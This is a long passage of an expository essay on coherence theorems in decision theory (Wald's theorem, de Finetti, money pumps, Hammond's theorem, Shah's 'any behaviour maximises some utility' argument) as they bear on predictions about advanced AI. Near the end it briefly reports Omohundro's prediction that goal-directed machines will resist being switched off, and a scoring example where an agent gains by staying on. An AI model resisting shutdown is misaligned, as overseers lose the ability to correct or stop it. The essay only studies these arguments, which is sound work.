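Wentworth introduced this theorem to the discussion of coherence in *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, a 2019 LessWrong post. He thought it was the missing link between arguments against circular preferences and Dutch book arguments, and much easier to follow than Wald's theorem. His informal proof counts equations and unknowns, so the weights it finds can be negative or add up to the wrong total. In the coin example, weights of 0.6 and 0.7 match both prices, and a Dutch book is still needed to rule them out. The separating hyperplane gives weights that match the prices, are nonnegative and have the right total, without a separate argument.

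Wentworth adds that the probabilities may not be unique. If an agent has priced only a ticket on rain, at $0.30, we can't tell how it would divide the other 0.7 between snow and dry weather. In reply to a reader, he explained that his version assumes an interest rate of zero. At 25% interest, a set of tickets certain to pay $1 next year should cost only 80 cents today.

The theorem in finance is slightly stricter than de Finetti's. In an article also called *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, the mathematician Walter Schachermayer requires the probabilities to be "equivalent" to the original ones, meaning that both assign zero to exactly the same events. An agent that priced a ticket on snow at zero would give one away, losing money if it snowed and gaining nothing if it didn't. This is a dominated strategy but not a sure loss, so de Finetti's theorem allows it. Ruling it out requires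 a positive probability for every possible state.

Both theorems depend on the agent buying and selling at the same price. Gilboa and Samuelson describe a fund manager who faces two possible long-run effects of global warming. One investment pays 1 in the first case and nothing in the second, another does the reverse, and a safe one pays 0.4 in both. She values all three at 0.4 and chooses the safe one. No single probability justifies this, because one of the two cases must be at least 50% likely. If she sold half a unit of each risky investment at her stated values and bought the safe one with the proceeds, she would lose 0.1 in both cases.

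The manager could reply that she doesn't trust any single probability. If she considers every probability from 40% to 60% and values each investment at its lowest average payoff, all three are worth 0.4 to her. But she would not sell either risky investment for less than 0.6. Gilboa and Samuelson prove that valuations like hers fit some set of probabilities if and only if no combination with at most one investment sold short is certain to lose. An agent with separate buying and selling prices can therefore avoid sure losses without assigning a single probability to each event.

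### Wald's theorem and a choice of routes

Wald's complete class theorem concerns an agent that doesn't know the state of the world and wants to keep its losses low. Suppose a captain must choose one of four routes before learning whether the wind will come from the north or the south. The delays, in hours, are as follows.

| Route | Delay in a north wind | Delay in a south wind | Chance of a north wind at which it is best |
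|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 62.5% or more |
| B | 4 | 4 | 37.5% to 62.5% |
| C | 9 | 1 | 37.5% or less |
| D | 6 | 3.5 | None |

No other single route dominates D, because A and B are slower in a south wind and C is slower in a north wind. But the captain could toss two coins, take C if both land heads, and take B otherwise. The average delay would then be 5.25 hours in a north wind and 3.25 in a south wind, both less than D's.

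D is also never the best route on average, whatever chance the captain gives a north wind, because it beats B only if that chance is below 20% and beats C only if it is above about 45%.

Wald proved that this is no coincidence. A prior is a set of probabilities for the states before any observation. When there are finitely many states and options, every option that no other option or mixture dominates is best for some prior. The proof in Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, goes roughly as follows:

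1. Plot each option as a point, with one coordinate for its loss in each state. Choosing between two options at known odds gives any point on the straight line between them, so the set of achievable points is convex. Here it is a triangle with corners A, B and C, and D lies inside.
2. Enlarge the set by adding every point that is at least as bad, in every state, as some achievable point. The enlarged set is still convex.
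3. Take an undominated option. It must lie on the boundary of the enlarged set. If it were inside, the agent could reduce its loss in every state at once.
4. Draw a hyperplane through this point with the whole enlarged set on one side. Its slope gives a weight for each state, such that the option's weighted total loss is no higher than that of any other point.
5. No weight can be negative. Adding loss in one state keeps a point inside the enlarged set, but with a negative weight it would bring the total below the option's own.
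6. At least one weight is positive, so we can divide the weights by their sum. They are now a prior, and the option has the lowest average loss under it.

For the mixture of B and C, the line passes through (4, 4) and (9, 1) and has weights of 3 and 5, which give a prior of 37.5% for a north wind and 62.5% for a south wind. Under this prior, the delay averages 4 hours for B, C and every mixture of the two, and about 4.4 hours for D.

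*Towards Machine Wald* (2015) outlines another proof, which treats the problem as a game against an adversary who chooses the state. The best strategies in finite games of this kind are mixtures, and the adversary's mixture of states serves as the prior.

Wald's theorem also covers rules that assign an action to each possible observation. Suppose a wind forecast is right four times in five, whichever way the wind blows. Taking A when the forecast is north and C when it is south gives an average delay of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6 hours in either wind, so always taking B is now dominated.

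Under any prior, a rule's average delay is a sum with one term for each forecast. The best rule minimizes each term by taking the route that is best after the captain updates the prior on that forecast in the standard way, by conditionalization (Bayes's rule). Philosophers have also defended conditionalization with bets made at different times, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*.

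### When the prior can contain zeros

If the prior gives every state a positive probability, a best option is undominated, because any option that dominated it would have a lower average loss. A dominated option can be best when the prior gives some state zero probability. For example, a captain who is certain of a north wind has no reason to prefer route A to a fifth route with delays of 1 hour in a north wind and 10 hours in a south wind, although A dominates it.

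In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley describes Wald's theorem as saying that a policy is undominated if and only if it is best for a prior that gives every state a positive probability. This is correct for finitely many states and mixtures of finitely many rules. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) take this result from a textbook by David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*.

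With infinitely many rules, the prior may have to give a state zero probability even if there are only two states. Suppose the achievable losses fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (2, 2). The leftmost point is (1, 2). Every other point has a greater loss in the first state, so no other point dominates (1, 2). But the only tangent to the disc there is vertical, so the corresponding prior gives the second state zero probability.

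Assigning zero probability to a possible event can also harm an agent whose probabilities look consistent. Polson and Zantedeschi consider a forecaster who predicts the next toss of a possibly biased coin from the proportion of heads so far. After three heads in three tosses, the forecast is 100% heads. They score forecasts by a logarithmic penalty, which is infinite when an event given zero probability occurs. For any coin that can land both ways, a run of identical results followed by the opposite result is always possible, so the forecaster's average loss is infinite. Adding half a head and half a tail to the count changes the forecast to 87.5% and keeps the loss finite, so this rule dominates the first.

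The first forecaster's probabilities for heads and tails always add up to 100%, so nobody can make a Dutch book against the forecaster at any one time. A forecaster can therefore be coherent in de Finetti's sense and still follow a rule that is dominated in Wald's sense. The first forecaster makes the same mistake as the agent that gave away tickets on snow. Polson and Zantedeschi's proof depends on the infinite penalty, though, and they say that a bounded loss would remove this particular problem.

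### Infinitely many states

When the state of the world is an unknown quantity with infinitely many possible values, as it often is, Wald's theorem needs further conditions. Roughly, losses must vary continuously, and the relevant sets must be bounded and include their limits. Duanmu and colleagues point out that without such conditions, some undominated rules are not best for any prior.

In a standard example, a statistician estimates an unknown number from one measurement. The measurement error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the penalty is the square of the distance between the estimate and the truth. The simplest rule is to report the measurement itself, which no other rule dominates even though it isn't the best rule under any prior. With a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, the best estimate is 90% of the measurement if the prior's standard deviation is 3, and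 about 99% if it is 10. Reporting the full measurement is the limit of these rules as the prior widens. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) reviews theorems under which every undominated rule is a limit of this general kind.

But some limits of best rules are dominated. With three or more unknown numbers, reporting the measurements is still such a limit, but the James–Stein estimator, which moves all the measurements towards a common point, has a lower average total penalty whatever the true values are. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) adds that other rules dominate the James–Stein estimator, and that in general we can't test a rule by going through every prior. Statisticians still don't know whether some familiar rules are dominated. Duanmu and colleagues give the example of the Graybill–Deal estimator, which combines several sets of measurements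 of the same quantity. They could show only that no rule in a restricted class dominates it.

Duanmu and colleagues restore an exact match by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. A rule is then undominated if and only if it is best, among ordinary rules, for a prior that gives every state a positive probability, even if only an infinitesimal one. They also show that, for bounded losses, every undominated rule is best for some finitely additive prior, the kind of probability that Savage's theorem allows.

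### What each theorem takes as given

| Result | What it takes as given | What it derives |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | Amounts of goods; more of each is better; the agent can repeat trades or make part of one | Relative values of the goods |
| De Finetti | The value of each bet's payoff in each state; one price for buying and selling; the agent will combine any bets | Probabilities |
| Wald | A numerical loss for each outcome in each state; the chance of each observation in each state; the agent can randomise at known odds | Prior weights for the states |

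Wald's theorem derives a prior, but not utilities. It takes the numerical losses as given, and changing their scale can change which options are dominated. Suppose the captain carries fruit that spoils in proportion to the cube of the delay. The losses are then 64 for B in either wind, 729 and 1 for C, and 216 and about 43 for D. If the chance of a north wind is 10%, D is now the best route, with an average loss of about 60, compared with 64 for B and 74 for C. D is therefore no longer dominated, even though the delays haven't changed.

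Randomising at known odds is an equally substantial assumption. A captain who tosses the two coins may end up on C in a north wind and arrive nine hours late, when D would have been only six hours late. The mixture beats D only on average, so a captain who takes D has not suffered a sure loss. To call D dominated, we must assume that the captain judges a coin toss by its average loss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed their axioms to reach that conclusion for known odds. Wald's theorem extends expected utility from known odds to unknown ones.

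Whether the fund manager chose a dominated option when she picked the safe investment depends on whether she accepts coin tosses at their average value. Neither risky investment dominates the safe one on its own, but a coin toss between them is worth 0.5 on average in both cases, compared with 0.4 for the safe investment.

Some economists have tried to derive both probabilities and utilities from choices. Gilboa and Samuelson describe a result by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito (2015), who assumed only that payoffs are sums of money. Echenique and Saito test whether a set of choices fits expected utility by checking a condition on products of price ratios. Their result does not show that a person who fails the test will suffer a sure loss.

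### Should these count as the primary coherence theorems?

Wentworth, in a passage quoted in Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems*, says that Wald's theorem, Savage's theorem and their variants show, roughly, that any system either acts like an expected utility maximiser under some probabilistic model or throws away resources. He stresses that, unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, these theorems generally derive the agent's probabilities instead of assuming them.

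This is a good reason to prefer Wald's theorem to von Neumann and Morgenstern's when we ask where an agent's beliefs about the world come from. Wald's theorem also gives the agent a reason to care, which Savage's does not, because a dominated rule does worse by a measure of loss that the agent already accepts. But Wald still assumes that we know the odds of the coin toss and the chance of each observation in each state. And Wentworth's summary is true only of systems for which something counts as a resource, so we can't tell whether Alice wasted fruit without knowing whether she likes it.

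Thornley objects that Wald's theorem assumes the agent's preferences over actions, in any given circumstances, are already complete and transitive. He is right, because the theorem compares actions by a numerical loss, and the ordering of numbers is complete and transitive. He also says that Dutch books restrict only an agent's degrees of belief. An agent could have perfect probabilities for every coin and horse race and still have circular preferences among pizzas.

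The geometry still applies to an agent with incomplete preferences, but it proves less. Suppose the captain cares about both delay and fuel but has never settled how to compare them. Each route has four coordinates, the delay and the fuel used in each wind, and the proof works as before. If no mixture of routes dominates the captain's choice, that choice minimises some weighted sum of the four. But under those weights an hour of delay may be worth ten litres of fuel in a north wind and two in a south wind, and the captain's choice tomorrow may fit different weights. We can therefore describe a single choice as if the captain had settled the comparison, but the theorem doesn't show that the captain has settled it or needs to.

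Some of the disagreement is about words. One reader of Thornley's post replied that a coherence theorem is any proof that an agent following certain principles has a certain property, which would obviously include von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Thornley accepted that it counts on this definition, but he was attacking the more specific claim that any agent which can't be represented as maximising expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy in some situation. None of the three theorems here proves this, because each assumes some parts of expected utility to derive another. To prove it, someone would have to show that the captain's failure to compare delay with fuel can itself lead to a dominated strategy. Money-pump arguments for completeness are attempts to show this.

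## Can money pumps establish the axioms of expected utility?

A captain who has never settled how to compare delay with fuel has incomplete preferences, and none of the theorems about sure losses shows that the captain will ever lose anything as a result. Money-pump arguments are meant to show this. The most rigorous are in the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). For each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, he looks for a sequence of offers that would lead anyone who violates the axiom to pay for something they could have kept for free. He thinks he has found one each for completeness, transitivity and independence, and has nearly found one for continuity.

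He assumes that agents know every offer in advance, because an agent who loses money to someone better informed isn't necessarily irrational. With this assumption, the pizza example no longer works.

### A pump for a diner who looks ahead

The diner ranks onion above pineapple, pineapple above mushroom, and mushroom above onion. The diner knows all the cook's offers, so they can use backward induction, working out the last choice first and then reasoning back to the beginning. If the diner had onion, they would accept the last offer and swap it for mushroom. Accepting onion therefore means ending up with mushroom, which the diner likes less than pineapple. So the diner pays the penny for pineapple and stops there, with a topping they prefer to the original one.

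Gustafsson gets round this by asking for the money first. The diner starts with mushroom again, and the cook makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as the diner accepts one:

1. keep the mushroom slice, for a penny;
2. swap it for onion;
3. swap it for pineapple.

At the third offer, the diner would take pineapple. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to pineapple, so the diner would accept onion instead. This means refusing the first offer would lead to onion, and the diner prefers mushroom to onion by more than a penny. The diner therefore pays a penny to keep the mushroom slice, although refusing all three offers would have kept it for free. By adding more rounds of offers, Gustafsson can raise the total payment above $1 million, as long as small payments don't change the diner's preferences.

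Some earlier pumps worked against agents with foresight, but only if an agent that had already chosen irrationally would still trust itself to choose rationally afterwards. This pump has the further advantage of not needing that assumption, because the diner's reasoning leads them to accept the first offer, which ends the game.

### What the pump assumes

Circular preferences alone don't produce the loss. The argument also needs several principles, which Gustafsson states separately:

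- If the agent strictly prefers one thing to another, it would pay some small amount for it.
- The agent uses backward induction.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- If some preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in any possible situation, they are irrational everywhere.
- Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from it.

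Gustafsson calls the last principle decision-tree separability. It forbids the diner, when deciding on the third offer, to consider that onion was available earlier. A diner who could consider this might refuse all three offers and keep the penny.

Under the fourth principle, it doesn't matter whether anyone will ever make these offers. That is reasonable if the question is whether the diner's preferences are rational. But Omohundro and Yudkowsky wanted to predict what machines will do, and a machine with circular preferences loses nothing this way if nobody makes it such offers.

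### The egg and the wedding album

The money pump for completeness needs a way to distinguish an agent that can't compare two things from one that finds them equally good. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley proposes adding a dollar to one of them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever one gets the extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. This is a preferential gap, a lack of preference that persists when one option is slightly improved. Making the person choose doesn't remove the gap, because they might pick at random.

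The simplest pump for such a person comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Here A is the egg, B is the album, and A− is the egg less a dollar.

```
Start with A
├── keep A ................. end with A
└── swap A for B
    ├── keep B ............. end with B
    └── swap B for A− ...... end with A−
```

The agent may make the first swap because it doesn't prefer A to B, and the second because it doesn't prefer B to A−. It then has the egg again but is a dollar poorer than if it had made neither swap. But its preferences don't require either swap, and if it stops at B, the exploiter has only traded an album for an egg.

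Thornley suggests that an agent can avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. If it has given up A for B, it will then refuse A−.

He also argues that following the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that it knows the offers, uses backward induction and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose it did. The agent has turned down A, the policy now forbids P because P is worse than A, and the only other option is Q, which is worse than P. By transitivity, Q is also worse than A, so the agent would have foreseen that turning down A could only lead to something worse, and would have kept A.

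A diner with circular tastes can also follow the policy, but after refusing onion, the diner would have to refuse pineapple too and keep a mushroom slice, despite preferring pineapple. An agent with a preferential gap has no such preference to override, which makes completeness much harder to defend with a money pump than the ban on circular preferences.

### Gustafsson's stronger pump

Gustafsson accepts that the simple pump is not enough, and builds one that is meant to force the agent to lose. He first argues that the agent should never have made the first swap:

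1. Making both swaps is irrational, because the agent pays for something it could have kept for free.
2. An irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice, unless the agent's beliefs or preferences are irrational.
3. The second choice can't be irrational. By separability only B and A− matter at that point, and the agent prefers neither.
4. So the first choice is irrational.
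5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later. So the first swap is irrational even if the agent then stops at B.

Under the resulting rule of precaution, an agent should not give up something for a later choice that might leave it with a worse version of the same thing, unless it prefers the other thing it might get.

The stronger pump uses this rule against the agent. Suppose it has the egg, and that fees of a dollar or two don't settle how the egg compares with the album. It hears up to four offers, which again stop when it accepts one:

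1. keep the egg, for $1;
2. keep the egg, for $2;
3. swap the egg for the album;
4. swap the egg for the album, for $1.

At the fourth offer, the agent might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with the album less $1, which is worse than the album, and could not lead to anything it prefers to the album. Under the rule, it therefore takes the album. The second offer then amounts to a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and the agent might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave it with the egg less $2, and could not lead to anything it prefers to the egg less $1. So it accepts the first offer and pays $1 for an egg it already had.

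An agent that follows Thornley's policy keeps all its money and ends up with either the egg or the album. It will not keep the egg for $2 after refusing to keep it for $1, and it will not pay for the album after refusing to take it for free.

One reader of Thornley's post objected to the rule of precaution. It would require someone with no preference between apples and bananas to choose a banana over an apple just because keeping the apple carried a tiny risk of later accepting a slightly worse banana, even though they could refuse that banana. The rule creates a preference where there was none, and the stronger pump relies on this step twice.

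Gustafsson would answer that an option the agent has already turned down is a sunk cost and gives it no reason to act. He may be right about what rationality requires, but Thornley points out that predicting what machines will do requires a different premise, that capable machines will in fact ignore options they have turned down. He sees no reason to expect this, since considering those options protects the machines from money pumps without overriding any of their preferences.

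But Thornley's policy needed repairs. Suppose an agent turns down $50 for a ticket with a 90% chance of paying $100, and the ticket loses. If someone then offers the agent $49, it must refuse under the policy, because $49 is worse than the $50 it turned down. After a reader raised this kind of case, Thornley restricted the policy to situations where the agent has learned nothing new about how its gambles turned out.

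Another reader described an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. If it picks C over A, it will then pay a penny to exchange C for B and another to exchange B for A. Thornley replied that an agent that knew the offers in advance would foresee this and pick A. But he accepted that the pump seems to work on an agent that doesn't know them, and said he had become less sure that it is reasonable to assume advanced machines will know them. The example supports transitivity rather than completeness, because transitivity requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C.

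### An agent made of several agents

John Wentworth's post *Why Subagents?* describes an agent with preferential gaps as a committee. Each member has a utility function, and the committee makes a trade only when it strictly prefers what it would get. In the captain's case, one member might care about delay and another about fuel. Such a committee never swaps the egg for the album, so the simple pump doesn't work on it.

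Thornley found a decision tree in which this rule fails. The agent can swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. A committee that refuses the first swap keeps the egg when it could have had the egg and a dollar. Thornley's policy, read literally, allows the same mistake, because an agent that keeps the egg at the first step has not yet turned anything down.

To avoid this mistake, the agent has to compare whole plans. Sami Petersen formalized this approach in 2023. Roughly, his agent rules out any plan that is worse than another available plan, then makes only choices that fit one of the remaining plans. This excludes keeping the egg in Thornley's tree and making both swaps in Chang's.

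In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argued that a committee would still do better to settle its disagreements in advance. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two opportunities the captain gets. If it lands heads, the captain can save three hours by burning 10 more litres of fuel. If it lands tails, the captain can save 30 litres by arriving an hour later. Each opportunity would be vetoed by a different member of the committee. But if the members agree before the toss to take whichever one comes up, they save an hour and 10 litres on average.

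This is the best reason to expect incomplete preferences to become complete over time, and it resembles Wald's theorem. A committee that takes every such bargain will act as if it had an exchange rate between hours and litres, at least for the opportunities it foresaw. But the argument assumes that each member judges a gamble by its average result. It also leaves open which exchange rate the members will agree on, so it gives an observer little help in predicting the captain's choices. And a committee that vetoes both opportunities never suffers a sure loss, because whichever way the coin lands, one member is better off than if the committee had accepted them.

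### Does a good memory amount to complete preferences?

Charlie Steiner, commenting on Thornley's post, thought that an agent following its policy would look as if it had complete preferences. The agent has gaps in its preferences and a memory, but to an observer it seems to value equally the options it first had to choose between, and after enough choices no gaps will be visible.

Thornley partly agreed. Once an agent has chosen the egg over the album, it must act as if it prefers the egg to the album minus a dollar. But it may still choose either one when offered the egg or the album, or the egg or the album plus a dollar. After a sufficiently wide variety of choices, it would have to act as if its preferences were complete, though Thornley thought this might take a very long time or never happen.

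Even when this happens, the result is too weak to support Yudkowsky's forecast. Two identical machines that received the same offers in a different order could end up with different utility functions. Observers could fit a function to each machine's past choices, but they could not have worked it out from the machine's design.

Another commenter argued that decision theory is only about behaviour, so an agent that behaves as if it had complete preferences has them. Thornley replied with the example of an agent that pays to exchange vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If the agent cares about flavours, it is wasting money and has a reason to change, but if it cares about making that particular sequence of trades, it is getting what it wants. We therefore can't use a coherence argument to predict anything until we say what the agent's preferences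 are about. Once we have done so, we can detect a preferential gap from its behaviour alone.

Another objection was that a machine that must remember every option it has turned down might do better to use that memory for something else. The machine can save space by forgetting any rejected option that is worse than another rejected option, since anything worse than the forgotten option is also worse than the other one. But a machine with many options it can't compare would still have to keep a long list.

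Another reader pointed out that a system might need too much computation to work out how it ranks every possible trade, and might accept some gaps in its preferences instead. Gustafsson replies to a similar worry by arguing that completeness doesn't require an agent to store every ranking, just as a calculator can use a short procedure to find any sum without storing them all. This addresses storage but not time, because comparing two complicated plans, unlike adding two numbers, may be slow.

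Commenters also objected to Thornley's narrow definition of "coherence theorem". One said his title was like claiming that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem can fail. Thornley replied that a broader definition can't support a conclusion that requires the narrow one. He is right about this, even if the title is objectionable, because calling the result of a money pump a theorem doesn't make its assumptions true.

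### Two pennies and a coin toss

Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they fail if the argument for completeness fails. This is true of the full axioms, but *Money-Pump Arguments* doesn't list completeness as a premise of its arguments for the ban on circular preferences or for a weaker version of independence. The weaker version, which the Allais pattern still violates, says only that if an agent prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with a third must not reverse the preference.

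Yudkowsky's two-penny pump for the Allais pattern uses a switch with two settings. If a coin lands heads, the agent gets $1 million for certain on setting 1, or a 90% chance of $5 million on setting 2. If it lands tails, the agent gets nothing. The agent starts on setting 1, pays a penny to move to setting 2 before the toss, and pays another to move back if the coin lands heads.

| | Heads | Tails |
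|---|---|---|
| Pays whenever it prefers the other setting | $1 million less 2 cents | A loss of 1 cent |
| Leaves the switch alone | $1 million | Nothing |

The agent loses money whichever way the coin lands. But an agent with foresight knows that it would move the switch back, so it doesn't pay the first penny.

Gustafsson's pump for independence also works against this agent. The agent starts with the switch on setting 2 and can pay a penny before the coin toss to lock it there. If it doesn't pay and the coin lands heads, it can move the switch to setting 1 for free, and it foresees that it would. Refusing to pay therefore gives it a 50% chance of $1 million, while paying gives it a 45% chance of $5 million, less a penny. It prefers the second, so it pays. Whatever happens, it ends up a penny poorer than if it had neither locked nor moved the switch.

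### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that two principles about choices over time imply independence. Dynamic consistency requires an agent to carry out the plan it made at the start. The second principle, which he called consequentialism, requires the agent's choice at any point to depend only on what is still possible. This principle is close to Gustafsson's separability and is unrelated to the moral theory called consequentialism.

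The main step of the argument starts with an agent that prefers X to Y. With probability p, the agent will get to choose between them, and otherwise it will get Z.

1. If the agent reaches the choice, Z is no longer possible. By consequentialism it chooses as if Z had never been possible, so it takes X.
2. By dynamic consistency, taking X must also have been its plan at the start.
3. At the start, planning to take X meant choosing X with probability p and Z otherwise, over Y with probability p and Z otherwise. This is what independence requires.

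The argument also assumes that the agent cares only about the overall odds of each result, not the order in which the coin tosses and choices occur. People who show the Allais pattern can accept this assumption, although one defender of independence has claimed that it is the same thing as independence. They can agree that a coin toss followed by a 90% chance gives a 45% chance overall, and still prefer the certain million once the coin has landed heads.

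An agent that breaks independence must therefore give up at least one of Hammond's principles, and its losses depend on which one it gives up. In 1990, the philosopher Edward McClennen distinguished two kinds of agent. A sophisticated chooser keeps consequentialism, predicts its later choices and plans around them, like the agent that paid to lock the switch. A resolute chooser makes the best plan at the start and follows it. It leaves the switch on setting 2, pays nothing and keeps its 45% chance of $5 million, but if the coin lands heads, it has to turn down a certain $1 million for a 90% chance of $5 million.

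Gustafsson argues that resolute choice does not defend the agent's preferences. If the agent still prefers the certain million after the toss, turning it down is irrational, because its preferences are supposed to take into account everything it cares about. If the agent changes its preferences when it adopts the plan, it avoids the loss only by giving up the preferences it was trying to defend, which Gustafsson counts as a success for money-pump arguments.

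The first half of this argument doesn't show that a resolute machine would lose money. A programmer could write a machine that compares complete plans once, at the start, and then carries out the one it ranks highest without comparing anything again. The exploiter would get nothing from this machine, though Gustafsson could still call its behaviour irrational.

### The 2026 debate about independence

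LessWrong users debated this gap at length in March 2026. The debate began with a comparison between independence and Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to derive from his other axioms before they found that consistent geometries exist without it. The argument against independence was that Hammond's principles imply it, but an agent needs only the first of them to avoid a money pump.

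This reasoning is sound, and the resolute chooser is an example. However, commenters successfully challenged some of the supporting claims. For instance, the opening post said that sophisticated choosers are also safe from money pumps. Thornley pointed out that they sometimes must settle for plans that are worse than others available at the start, which counts as a money pump on the usual definition. The post's author then added a correction.

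The post also drew on ergodicity economics, a research programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters, which holds that an agent should maximise the long-run growth rate of its wealth. If an agent can repeatedly bet any fraction of its wealth at even odds, with a 60% chance of winning, its wealth grows fastest, by about 2% a bet, when it stakes 20% each time. If the sums it could win or lose didn't depend on its wealth, it should maximise its average gain instead. The post concluded that the agent's utility function depends on its situation, which independence forbids.

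A commenter replied that the agent might have the same preferences throughout. Staking 20% is also the best policy for someone who always maximises the expected logarithm of their final wealth, and that person satisfies independence. When many bets are small compared with their wealth, the same person will act almost as if they were maximising average gains. The best policy changes with the situation, but the ranking of gambles over final wealth doesn't have to. Showing that independence fails would require a case in which the ranking itself reverses. Another commenter made the same complaint about the post's appeal to sticking to a plan, since agents that satisfy independence also stick to their plans.

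The post also used growth rates to defend the Ellsberg pattern, in which people avoid bets with unknown odds. In the standard example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Like the Allais pattern, this violates independence, and Gustafsson describes a money pump that exploits it.

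The post argued that uncertainty about the odds lowers the average growth rate. For a fixed stake, though, its formula is linear in the probability of winning, so the average of the growth rates at 25% and 75% is exactly the growth rate at 50%. Unknown odds do prevent an agent from choosing the ideal stake for the true odds, but this only gives the agent a reason to want information, and an agent that maximises expected utility has the same reason.

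The most interesting evidence against consequentialism in the debate came from Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment unrelated to the Allais pattern. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert, can tell whether the traveller would pay $100 on reaching the city, and will take them there only if they would. A traveller who considers only what is still possible will have no reason to pay once in the city, so the driver leaves them behind. One commenter noted that such a traveller, if they valued their life at $1 million, would pay almost that much to anyone who could force them to hand over the $100 later. This traveller may satisfy every axiom of expected utility. They lose because they ignore the past, as consequentialism and separability require.

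Supporters of updateless decision theory draw a similar lesson. In this theory, an agent chooses a policy for all the situations it might face and follows it whatever it observes. The post counted the theory as another argument against independence. But a commenter objected that such an agent can still satisfy independence when it ranks policies, and would appear to violate it only to someone who looked at its choices one at a time.

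### Which premises could a machine violate without loss?

Separability is the easiest premise to give up. A machine that remembers what it has turned down, or follows a plan, can have preferential gaps and still avoid paying for something it could have kept for free in every pump described here. It needs foresight and some memory, but it doesn't have to override any preference. It may still miss bargains that would have benefited it on average, such as the captain's agreement about hours and litres.

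The same method protects a machine with the Allais pattern, as long as it can turn down a guaranteed million when its plan requires it. Doing so doesn't conflict with the machine's preferences if they are only about whole plans, but if it also has preferences at each step, it must sometimes act against them. A machine with circular preferences is in a worse position, because it would always prefer some other available option to the one it ends up with.

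It could also do without continuity. For example, an agent might refuse to accept even the smallest risk of death for a second apple. Gustafsson shows that such an agent would pay a fixed sum to remove any risk of death, even one in a trillion. Someone could take its money repeatedly and almost never have to give it anything in return. But each payment slightly lowers the agent's risk of death, so Gustafsson calls this only "almost a money-pump argument".

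Backward induction is harder to give up. When offered the right series of trades, a machine that considers one offer at a time and remembers nothing will lose money if its preferences are circular, and may lose money if it has a preferential gap. A machine with a fixed utility function over what it owns doesn't need foresight or memory to avoid these loops. It accepts a trade only if its utility does not fall, so no series of trades can bring it back to where it started with less money.

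## Can a coherence theorem say anything if every behaviour maximises some utility function?

Under the kind of theorem sketched on Arbital, an agent must be following a dominated strategy if we can't view its behaviour as fitting a consistent ordering of preferences. A machine with a utility function over its whole history of trades, instead of over what it owns, could maximise its utility by going round a loop of trades. In December 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that we can always view an agent's behaviour as fitting a consistent ordering of preferences. If he is right, such a theorem could be true without excluding any behaviour.

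### A utility function for any behaviour

For any agent, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to the complete history of its behaviour and 0 to every other possible history. Whatever the agent did, it got the highest utility available. As AI Impacts puts it, any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could rate that history above all others.

The diner who paid a penny to end up with the original mushroom slice could accept or refuse each of three offers, so there were eight possible histories. If the diner assigned a utility of 1 to accepting all three offers and 0 to each of the other seven histories, refusing every offer would have been worse by the diner's own standards, so the strategy would not have been dominated. The same method would justify any other pattern, such as accepting only the second offer.

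Shah's own version scores each step separately. It starts from the agent's policy, a rule that gives the agent's action after every possible history. The agent scores 1 when it takes the action its policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. Following the policy earns the maximum at every step, so this version also works when events depend on chance.

The idea had appeared in an earlier paper, and a co-author of that paper pointed out a problem. If an agent's policy is to switch itself off at the third step, following it earns 3 points. Staying on would lose the agent the third point but might earn it one at each of the next ten steps, for a total of 12. To prevent this, the agent must score nothing after its first departure from the policy. Shah replied that he had assumed a process that never ends, for which either scoring rule works.

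Shah didn't think this made von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem useless. Describing an arbitrary set of choices among ten outcomes takes 45 entries, one for each pair. If the choices are transitive, a ranked list of the ten outcomes is enough, and if they satisfy all the axioms, ten numbers are enough to determine every choice among infinitely many gambles. But the axioms don't limit what counts as an outcome. When the outcomes are complete histories, only one of them ever happens, and an observer can always rank that one first.

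His examples included a robot that twitches at random and an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with "A". Both maximise expected utility on this construction, and nobody can exploit them, but neither has a goal in the ordinary sense. Omohundro's predictions that machines will resist being turned off are about machines with goals. Shah agreed that people would probably build such machines, but he regarded this as a fact about people, not a consequence of the mathematics.

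In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez called Shah's argument technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between the axioms and goals. Another critic looked for that connection in complexity, arguing that a machine with arbitrary responses to every possible history would need a look-up table larger than the physical universe, so real machines must be more orderly. Shah's counterexample was a random number generator wired to a motor, which is easy to build.

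The utility function that fits this simple robot is complicated. If the robot twitches left or right twenty times, there are 1,048,576 possible sequences, and the function that picks out the one that occurred is just a record of what the robot did, so nobody could have used it to predict the next twitch.

### Ngo's doubts about real behaviour

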